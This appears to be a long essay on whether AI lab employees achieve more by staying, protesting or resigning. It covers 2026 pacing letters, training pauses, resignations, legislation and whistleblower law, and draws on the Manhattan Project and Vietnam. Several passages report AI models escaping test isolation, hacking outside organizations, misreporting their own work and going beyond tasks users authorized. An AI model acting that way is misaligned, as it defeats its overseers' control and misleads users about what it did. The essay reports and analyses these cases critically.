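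The letter's modest wording was useful and perhaps deliberate. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that so many people could sign because the letter called for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown and did not spell out the threat to human survival. The signers' comments show the drawback of this approach. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI says he does not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than panic.

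John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company, gave the best reason to think the letter mattered. He wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that it helps establish "common knowledge", meaning that people know others share their worry and know that those others know it too. Luban described officials who looked around, saw nobody alarmed and carried on. A public list of more than a thousand names makes that harder, and a nervous employee can see from it whom she could approach. The letter may also have made executives more willing to talk about slowing down. Altman suggested on a podcast the same day that the industry might have to pace itself, though he gave the behaviour of OpenAI's own models as the reason.

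Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, was also involved in the letter as a co-founder of Guidelight AI Standards, one of two nonprofits that helped organize it.

### Pauses after the break-ins

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its own test models had escaped a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations during tests. Both companies slowed down in August. OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*.

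Anthropic paused some training too. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave its pretraining researchers security tasks and stopped developing new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. A company that only wanted to look careful would hardly stop work on features that customers pay for. Axios added that neither company was stopping altogether.

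Fortune (2026) reported that the companies acted partly in response to the concern that had produced the employees' letter. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the letter and the break-ins came so close together. Even if the staff had been silent, the companies would have had good reasons to pause, since customers were worried and both companies needed to find out what their models had done. Anthropic mentioned the letter in its announcement, but in connection with how it might coordinate the pace of development in future. A reasonable guess is that the break-ins caused the pauses and the staff affected how long and how thorough they were.

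The pauses were also short, and the companies decided for themselves when to end them. Adler told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

His complaint soon looked justified. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in its isolation and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. Insiders clearly deserve credit for building the monitor, but those responsible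 for acting on the alarm took ten times as long to respond as the monitor took to raise it.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had done, and that it went beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the company abandoned the launch after researchers flagged the behaviour.

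Of these cases, this one is closest to the safety engineer's own work. Employees whose job was to test a model found a problem, and the launch the company had already planned did not happen. Few steps separated their findings from the decision, and the head of the team has described those steps publicly.

Still, any customer would object to the faults they found, which were that the model took liberties and misreported its work. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold it back, apart from the danger. Jain said the model had become less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and the same persistence seems to have made it overstep. The company was also under heavy scrutiny that month. A harder test of a safety team's influence would be a model that obeyed its users perfectly and sold well but brought the company closer to building something nobody could control. No public case shows a safety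 team stopping a launch for that reason alone.

The cancellation didn't delay the series for long either. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November, when Zvi listed it among that week's new models in *AI #195*. If it behaves better than the cancelled model, the testers mitigated some of the risk. They delayed OpenAI's progress by a few weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, since the company could keep learning from a model it chose not to sell.

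### Whether to train the next model

By November the argument inside the companies had expanded from releasing models to training them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be sold safely. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether. Several said that executives did not grasp how severe the risk was or might put profit first.

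Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. He wanted time to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

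Press reports of a staff revolt did not force Amodei to delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out. Employees may have argued for it in private before then. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", and Evan Hubinger had been saying publicly since September that development was getting too fast to keep safe. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice, and no public evidence shows who first proposed it.

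Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. The objection is fair, but the author concedes that a company that lies in a prospectus runs a legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time. He also said that he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

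Anthropic adopted another rule that bears more directly on human replacement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The July signers feared that AI would speed up its own development, and the rule slows this only weakly. The company decides for itself which research counts as safety, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

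### Tests, releases and the project itself

| Case | Who could grant it | What insiders got | How long it lasted | Whether insiders caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google's executives | No renewal, and a pledge against weapons | Pledge until 2025 | Yes |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | The board itself | His removal | Five days | Yes |
| Altman's return, 2023 | The board | His job back, three directors out | Still in force | Yes, with Microsoft's help |
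| Superalignment team, 2023 | OpenAI's executives | A promise of computing power | Ten months | Probably |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Anthropic's leaders | A rule they could invoke | Until February 2026 | Unknown |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Governments | Endorsement by two companies | Too early to say | Yes, for the endorsements |
| Training pauses, August 2026 | Executives at both companies | Some weeks without some training | Weeks | Partly, though the break-ins mattered more |
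| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's executives | A cancelled launch | Successor out by November | Yes |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Anthropic's leaders | At least six weeks | Planned until January | Unknown |

Insiders have had the most success changing how companies test and monitor their models. They often need no concession from anyone to do this, because designing tests and monitors is their job. They have also influenced releases, but the evidence is mainly one well-documented case, which led to a delay of weeks. An employee who hopes to make particular products safer can cite Astra with some confidence.

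Control over releases protects less against human replacement than against a faulty medicine, which harms nobody while it stays in the laboratory. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. An AI system that escapes human control may well do so while the company is training it or using it for research, before any release committee meets. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The safety engineer, who tests each model before release, might do more good by asking to test it before her colleagues start using it.

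The companies have paused training for weeks at a time, then resumed or said when they expect to. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to staff and how much to the accidents. No insider has ended or permanently limited the pursuit of superhuman AI at any leading company. The only people who used formal power against a chief executive lost that power within days, and the clearest statements about limits have come from the companies' leaders. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, according to UA.News, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence might surpass humans.

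This is weak evidence that insiders could never stop a project, because few of them had asked to before 2026. The employees who want training to end are a minority of unknown size, but the 700 who brought Altman back showed that a large majority can force a company to reverse a major decision within a week if its members are willing to leave. Someone who stays in the hope of a similar moment is relying more on her colleagues' opinions than on her own reports. She can find out what those opinions are, starting with the July signatures.

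### What outsiders don't see

These cases are not a fair sample, because all of them became public. When an engineer privately talks her manager out of a reckless experiment, neither of them announces it. When she fails, she may say nothing for fear of losing her job or her shares. Devin Kim's complaints at xAI came to light only because he sued.

Public reports can overstate or understate how often insiders succeed. Suppose staff raise 100 serious objections in a year and win 20 of them. If the company advertises ten of those wins and eight of the 80 refusals leak, the public will conclude that insiders win more often than not. Now suppose staff win 60, but only three of those wins become public, while angry employees reveal ten of the 40 refusals. The public will think insiders win less than a quarter of the time. These numbers are invented, but outsiders don't have the information to tell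 which case is closer to the truth.

Companies' incentives have also shifted. Anthropic listed its delay as a risk factor in its prospectus because caution can cost investors money. Five weeks later, Amodei publicly cited the same delay as evidence of a higher safety standard. A company that gains customers and recruits by looking careful will publicize more of its concessions, so a growing list of concessions doesn't necessarily mean that staff are winning more arguments.

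Independent evaluators working inside a company with the same access as its employees could see some of what the public misses. OpenAI has agreed to admit some in a limited form, according to Zvi, in *AI #197*, though they will help outsiders only if they are free to publish what they find. Meanwhile, the engineer can ask her longest-serving colleagues about the last ten times someone objected to a release or a training run, what the company did, and whether it had already planned to do that. Ten cases would be a small sample, but they would come from her own company and include objections that failed.

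## What people change by resigning or by working from outside

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the whole thread. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had and were racing anyway, which he called a "hubristic gamble". He also said that executives who spoke carefully to the press were admitting their fear in private.

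Coxon ended by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". The safety engineer's lesser-evil argument starts from the same premise, that the project will go ahead whether or not she takes part. Coxon wanted his readers to demand different conditions. If enough of them did, the premise would become less true.

His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Leaving also cost him a lot of money. Anthropic's staff had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares, and he reportedly left after four (NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*). Ten weeks later the company's stock-market listing made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains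 de géants privés* (2026).

Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, however. At Stanford on 9 November the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why, and he answered, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." After days of ridicule he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organizations, which he did not name (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)). Reich thought that giving up the shares would make him more credible. This is a fair moral point, since Coxon stood to profit from what he condemned. But a shareholder who calls for OpenAI to slow down is arguing against his own financial interest, so the shares are no reason to think he was exaggerating the danger.

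### Two colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". According to Nolan, he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks also agreed, noting that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure tests. Both men kept their jobs. They and Coxon had worked at the same company and saw the danger similarly, so their choices can be compared more directly than most.

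Resigning gave Coxon an audience and the freedom to campaign. He could accuse his former employer by name and suggest a temporary ban on making models more capable. In November he joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. Hubinger and Marks made his account more credible by endorsing it. Anthropic could have dismissed him as a junior researcher who had stayed four months, but it could hardly dismiss the head of its alignment research that way. Nolan identifies their endorsement as the difference between this resignation and earlier ones.

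Coxon drew far more readers to what Hubinger thought that week, and Hubinger and Marks gave reporters more than one young man's word against a company's. The value of leaving or staying depended on someone else doing the other, so an employee can't judge it by looking only at her own options. If several colleagues have already left and spoken, someone senior may help more by staying and confirming what they said.

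Hubinger and Marks also kept their access. They can see the next model and may be able to change how the company tests it, whereas Coxon knows only what he knew in September and can't discuss all of it. On 13 November he wrote that a chart Anthropic had shown to investors was an important factor in his resignation. It traced improvements in pretraining efficiency, and he read it as showing that they were accelerating. The vertical axis had no numbers, and a footnote said that the points were approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT called the chart empty of content for that reason, while a former Anthropic employee took the footnote for routine legal wording. Coxon probably had the information to settle the argument. He said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would keep to his confidentiality agreement, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo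 que un gráfico de su salida* (2026).

At Stanford he said he was not convinced that staying to do safety research would have had less impact than resigning, and that he might go back. Ten days later he told the news agency AFP that there was too little time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down. These remarks are hard to reconcile. If he is right about politics, his resignation should be judged by its political effects.

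### What followed in Washington

Senator Bernie Sanders responded the day after Coxon resigned, saying that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The resignation did not prompt the plan for the bill, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

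On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The essay urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman matched the commitment the same day, while Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

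Amodei published four days after the resignation, which may have affected his timing or how urgently he wrote. But he had other reasons to publish. He had signed the July letter on pacing, and on 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model reaching outside systems. Coxon had not asked for embedded evaluators, and a company probably needs more than four days to decide to let them in. OpenAI's pause later that month is even less connected to Coxon, since an agent in training had just escaped its isolation.

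The resignation changed what politicians talked about. Reuters reported that alarm had grown after it (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, carried by Ya Libnan, 2026). Senators were then discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, opened *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026) with Coxon's warning, which she said had sent shockwaves through Washington. She went on to recommend a draft law she had released earlier in the year and to complain about chatbots, copyright and electricity bills. Politicians seem to have used the attention mostly to promote legislation they already had.

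President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their plans to slow down broke antitrust law. The Sanders and Casar bill, which appeared on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and set penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that current employees endorsed it by name, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". The employees asked Congress to ban something their employers were racing to build,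 and did so without resigning.

In late September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the president and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, though this includes people who were angry about electricity prices. By 1 December more than two dozen House members had joined a new bipartisan AI safety caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

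Casar had wanted his bill to be a top priority if the Democrats won, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But at the start of December, lawmakers were reworking the milder FRONTIER Act, which two representatives had introduced in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The new draft adds disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, the danger Coxon has stressed most. That addition brings the bill closer to what Coxon wanted, whoever proposed it.

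Congress had still passed no such law by then. Trump can veto one until January 2029, and the new majorities of 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate are well short of the two thirds needed to override him. So after three months Coxon has gained a large share of the public's attention and perhaps some influence on the wording of bills, but no binding limit on any company.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

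Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

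In May 2024, the same week Jan Leike resigned, the news site Vox reported on the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed by them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the promise. The steps from Kokotajlo's refusal to the press coverage to the company's retreat are easy to trace, and nobody has suggested another reason for OpenAI to drop the terms that week. Kokotajlo needed reporters and leaked documents to win, but a former employee who had signed could not have spoken to reporters so freely.

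Because of him, former employees who had signed could also criticize the company without losing money. The change required little of OpenAI and did not slow its models, which may be why the company agreed to it so quickly.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several signed anonymously. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators, to accept open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

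No leading company adopted the whole list, but California later made one item law by requiring large developers to give some of their staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The letter contained no technical secrets and accused nobody of a particular dangerous act. It was useful because it described a problem that legislation could fix.

Kokotajlo went on to write forecasts from outside the company. His 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, written with several colleagues, describes AI companies automating their own research and losing control of the resulting systems. Vice-President J. D. Vance said that he had read it. Someone who leaves a company can do useful work that the company would probably not have published, an option that comparisons between staying and leaving often omit.

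### Mrinank Sharma's farewell

Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse. When he left in February 2026, he published a letter saying that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a whole set of connected crises. He wrote that he had seen, in himself and in the organization, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to return to Britain and perhaps study poetry.

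The letter attracted a lot of press for a few days. It did not call for a specific law or for Anthropic to reverse a specific decision, and no public evidence suggests that it changed the law or Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause later that month, but the two events have no known connection.

Coxon had the greater effect, although Sharma was more senior. Coxon made specific accusations and spoke after a summer in which AI models had broken into real companies, when journalists and politicians were already looking for someone to explain what was happening. Sharma may not have wanted to start a campaign, and he had no duty to. A resignation can be a decision about how to spend one's own life, and it would be unfair to judge it as a failed attempt at politics. The safety engineer, though, would be leaving to reduce a danger, so she should decide beforehand what she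 is asking for and from whom.

### The Manhattan Project

An older comparison is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain who joined the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944 to help build the first atomic bomb. He hated the idea of the bomb, but thought only the threat of retaliation would prevent Hitler from using one. By his later account, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its attempt to build a bomb, and he asked to leave.

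When Joseph Rotblat decided to leave the Manhattan Project, security officers suspected him of being a spy. He agreed not to discuss his reasons, and his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He left at Christmas 1944, and the first bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert less than seven months later. His departure had no visible effect on the project, and it could not inspire his colleagues because they did not know why he had gone.

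Other scientists objected from inside the project. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, had joined its Chicago laboratory on condition that he could give someone at the highest level his views on using the bomb. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven, which warned in its report that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and start an arms race. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Franck carried the report to Washington but did not get to see the secretary of war. Days later an official panel of four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

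Leo Szilard, who had helped start the atomic bomb effort in 1939, then organized a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms. Seventy scientists signed. Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos. Groves held on to it until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Truman apparently never saw it.

None of them changed how the bomb was used. Franck had negotiated the best condition he could, but it only got him a hearing with people who didn't have to agree with him. The Chicago objectors did leave a report showing that people who understood the weapon had foreseen the arms race and offered an alternative.

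The scientists had more success after the war, once the bomb was no longer secret. Some from the project campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had served on Franck's committee, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Rotblat helped set up the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought Soviet and Western scientists together and contributed to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

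Szilard, who stayed on the bomb project, also took part in Pugwash, which suggests that Rotblat did not have to resign in 1944 to do his later work. Resigning may have given Rotblat authority, because he could ask other scientists to put conscience first and point out that he had done so. The scientists who stayed could act sooner because they were famous for making the bomb. Both he and they were most effective as outsiders with inside knowledge, speaking openly to legislators or foreign colleagues.

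These two cases are a limited guide for AI employees. Wartime secrecy prevented Rotblat from resigning in protest, so his case shows the effect of leaving silently, whereas Coxon could explain himself to millions of people the same evening. The people who stayed at Chicago had an easier moral position than the engineer, since they thought their country might need the bomb and objected mainly to one way of using it. An AI employee who thinks the product itself could end human control can't put off the argument until after it is first used.

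### Critics who were never employees

Outsiders can criticize a company freely because they have signed no agreement with it, own no shares it can cancel, and don't need to stay on good terms with a manager. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, published a list of complaints about Anthropic. They included its $500 billion in computing deals, its abandoned promise to slow down, and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for its models' break-ins, a claim the company later walked back. He also criticized a leaked draft bill of Anthropic's that would have overridden much state law. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei personally replied at length, listing sacrifices the company had made for safety. Few employees could have made those criticisms publicly without expecting repercussions at work.

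However, almost everything on Calvin's list came from announcements or leaks. An outsider can see that a company has changed its policy, but not which tests it skipped that month or whether its staff objected. Lau and colleagues noted that the *New York Times* revealed in late September that OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Outsiders could not have learned this unless someone inside was willing to talk.

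Despite this handicap, outsiders have had some success with legislators. Encode and other groups backed a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for certain catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker law, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law, taking effect in January 2027. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more, one on certifying independent AI evaluators and one on registering auditors. These laws are modest, and none prevents a company from training a model. But they bind companies that would prefer to do nothing, which no resignation has done by itself.

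Federal law may undo some of this. The package behind the FRONTIER Act would have put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft under discussion in December would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules. A pretraining researcher who has just quit is unlikely to notice the difference, because that takes someone who follows bills for a living.

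Former insiders and outside advocates therefore need each other. Legislators want to hear from a witness who has seen the work, but the witness usually has no draft bill or lobbyist and, after a few months, no current information. If the engineer takes the job at the research institute, she might achieve more by explaining to lawyers like Calvin which tests a company can fake than by writing a viral post.

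### What the law protects

In the United States, no federal law specifically protects AI employees who warn about danger. General laws protect people who report crimes, fraud or breaches of safety rules, but building a system that might escape human control breaks no federal rule. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security failures, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to the public. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

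Sen. Chuck Grassley tried to hurry the AI Whistleblower Protection Act through in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Twenty-two groups have supported it in a letter (Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January, it lapses and has to be reintroduced.

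Since January 2026, California's law has protected some employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which can include a model evading its developer's control. But late amendments narrowed the group it covers, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, and it now protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety engineer almost certainly qualifies, but the capability researcher, who may know more about how fast the next model is improving, probably doesn't. Coxon, as a pretraining researcher, probably wouldn't have qualified either. The law also doesn't protect anyone for talking to a newspaper.

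Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave its staff another protection, perhaps unintentionally. Federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report fraud on shareholders. If an engineer knows that the company's safety claims to investors are false, they can now report them as a securities violation, even if the danger itself is legal.

The European Union gives whistleblowers more protection. Its 2019 directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and people who have left. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Employees can report to the EU's AI Office anonymously. They can go to the press if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if the authorities fail to act in time. If an employee suffers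 a disadvantage after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

That last rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove the real reason, and that everyone still employed there will have noticed. An engineer in Paris would have a better chance than one in San Francisco, though most of the people who train the largest models work in California.

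None of these laws would have protected Coxon's thread, because he accused the companies of recklessness without alleging that they broke a rule, and he did so publicly. His care with confidential figures protected him, and perhaps his fame did too, since suing a man whom 100 million people had just read would have been bad publicity for a company about to sell shares.

### Leaving together, and being hard to replace

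A resignation can reduce a danger by informing people or by depriving the project of someone's work. Coxon's resignation informed people. Anthropic lost one researcher with four months' service and presumably managed without him. Projects can probably manage without most people who leave alone, which is why the earlier estimates of what the engineer would achieve by resigning counted only publicity.

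The second effect, lost work, grows faster than the number of people who leave at once. As an invented example, suppose a company has a team of 20 and can find at most two qualified replacements a month. If ten members leave one at a time, at least a month apart, and each position stays empty for a month, the company loses ten person-months of work. If all ten leave on the same day, it has ten empty positions in the first month, then eight, six, four and two, for a loss of 30 person-months. The remaining ten also have to train the newcomers. The loss is larger still when the people who leave know things that nobody else does, because new hires won't have that knowledge.

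Ten departures are also better evidence than one. One person may have quarrelled with his manager or misread the data, but it is harder to dismiss half a team that way. Coxon said at Stanford that the companies only "give lip service to slowing down" so that their staff won't leave en masse. That is his opinion, and he had reason to be cynical by then. If he is right, the threat of a mass departure already affects what executives say, but it has not yet made them slow down.

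Each employee has a reason to wait for the others, since by resigning alone she would lose her job and change little. One solution is a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed it. The engineer could promise to resign if 100 colleagues make the same promise. OpenAI's staff used something similar in 2023, but Microsoft had offered them all jobs. No research institute could employ several hundred people who left to stop a project, and joining a rival AI company would defeat the purpose.

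A mass departure would also leave the next model to colleagues who weren't worried, which matters a great deal unless the departure stops the work. The group would do best to include capabilities staff who are hard to replace, and some of its safety staff might agree to stay behind. If only safety testers leave, the work may not slow at all, since a company can release a model with fewer tests.

This kind of pressure is probably weakening. Anthropic says that Claude already leads 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. As that share rises, the company will need fewer people to keep going, and a walkout that would have halted a training run in 2026 may be only an inconvenience a few years later. Meanwhile, the listing has made it easier for employees to leave, because those whose shares are now worth millions can afford to go once they are free to sell. For some Anthropic staff, the next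 year or two may be when they can best afford to resign while the company still needs them most.

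## How staying to moderate turns into enabling

An employee who stays to moderate a project can end up serving it without changing her mind about it. James C. Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw this happen to officials who doubted the Vietnam War, including himself. He described it in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, a 1968 article in *The Atlantic*.

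### The effectiveness trap

Thomson thought that an official's most important asset was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that made other people listen to him. The most damaging rumor colleagues could spread about him was that he was losing his effectiveness. To keep it he had to choose his fights, and in front of a cabinet secretary or the president he felt an almost overwhelming urge to give way on one issue so that he could be effective on a later one. Even rich and famous men whose place in history was secure kept quiet. The same reasoning stopped officials from resigning, since anyone who left gave up any chance of preventing a few bad things.

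Each silence may be sensible on its own, but the official is likely to reason the same way about the next issue. Suppose the safety engineer expects her company to build a more dangerous model every six months and saves her influence for the most dangerous one. She will always have a reason to wait, and she may not recognize the last model she could have stopped.

She may also be wrong to think that her influence will last. In *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book about scientists who advise the US government, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel warned that keeping findings confidential to stay effective may make advisers less effective. Congress and the public can't hold an administration to account if they are poorly informed, so officials have less reason to listen to the adviser. The engineer's managers may likewise listen to her partly because a regulator could ask the same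 questions, but the regulator won't know what to ask if nobody tells him.

People rarely record what they choose not to say, so there is little evidence from AI companies beyond Coxon's claim that people there admit more fear in private than in public. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith expected informal social pressure to restrict what he said, regardless of his formal agreements with the company.

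Those who stay can reply that choosing one's fights is not cowardice, and that managers soon stop listening to someone who objects to everything. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) defends career diplomats on similar grounds, arguing that they have learned that policies change and may be better placed to change them from inside. The article calls this choice honourable provided that it is not "mere rationalization of timidity", and says it carries an obligation to keep fighting. This comes close to Luban's conditions for staying. It also gives the engineer a way to tell prudence from the trap, because if she is holding back to preserve her influence, she should be able to say when she last used it.

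### The dissenter with a set part

George Ball, the under secretary of state, spoke up about Vietnam. According to Thomson, his colleagues made him the official devil's advocate and invited him to state his case from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had heard him out. The escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed it when his superior called him his "favorite dove".

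Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. One episode suggests how little a full hearing achieved. In the summer of 1964 Johnson asked his advisers for the widest possible range of options on Vietnam. They agreed on bombing the North and presented it alongside two alternatives that no president could choose, which amounted to blowing up the world and running away. Still, he conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before 1966.

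In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman discussed Thomson's article. He thought that once a dissenter has a recognized role, his colleagues can predict his objections and discount them. By agreeing to play this role as a member of the team, the dissenter also gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

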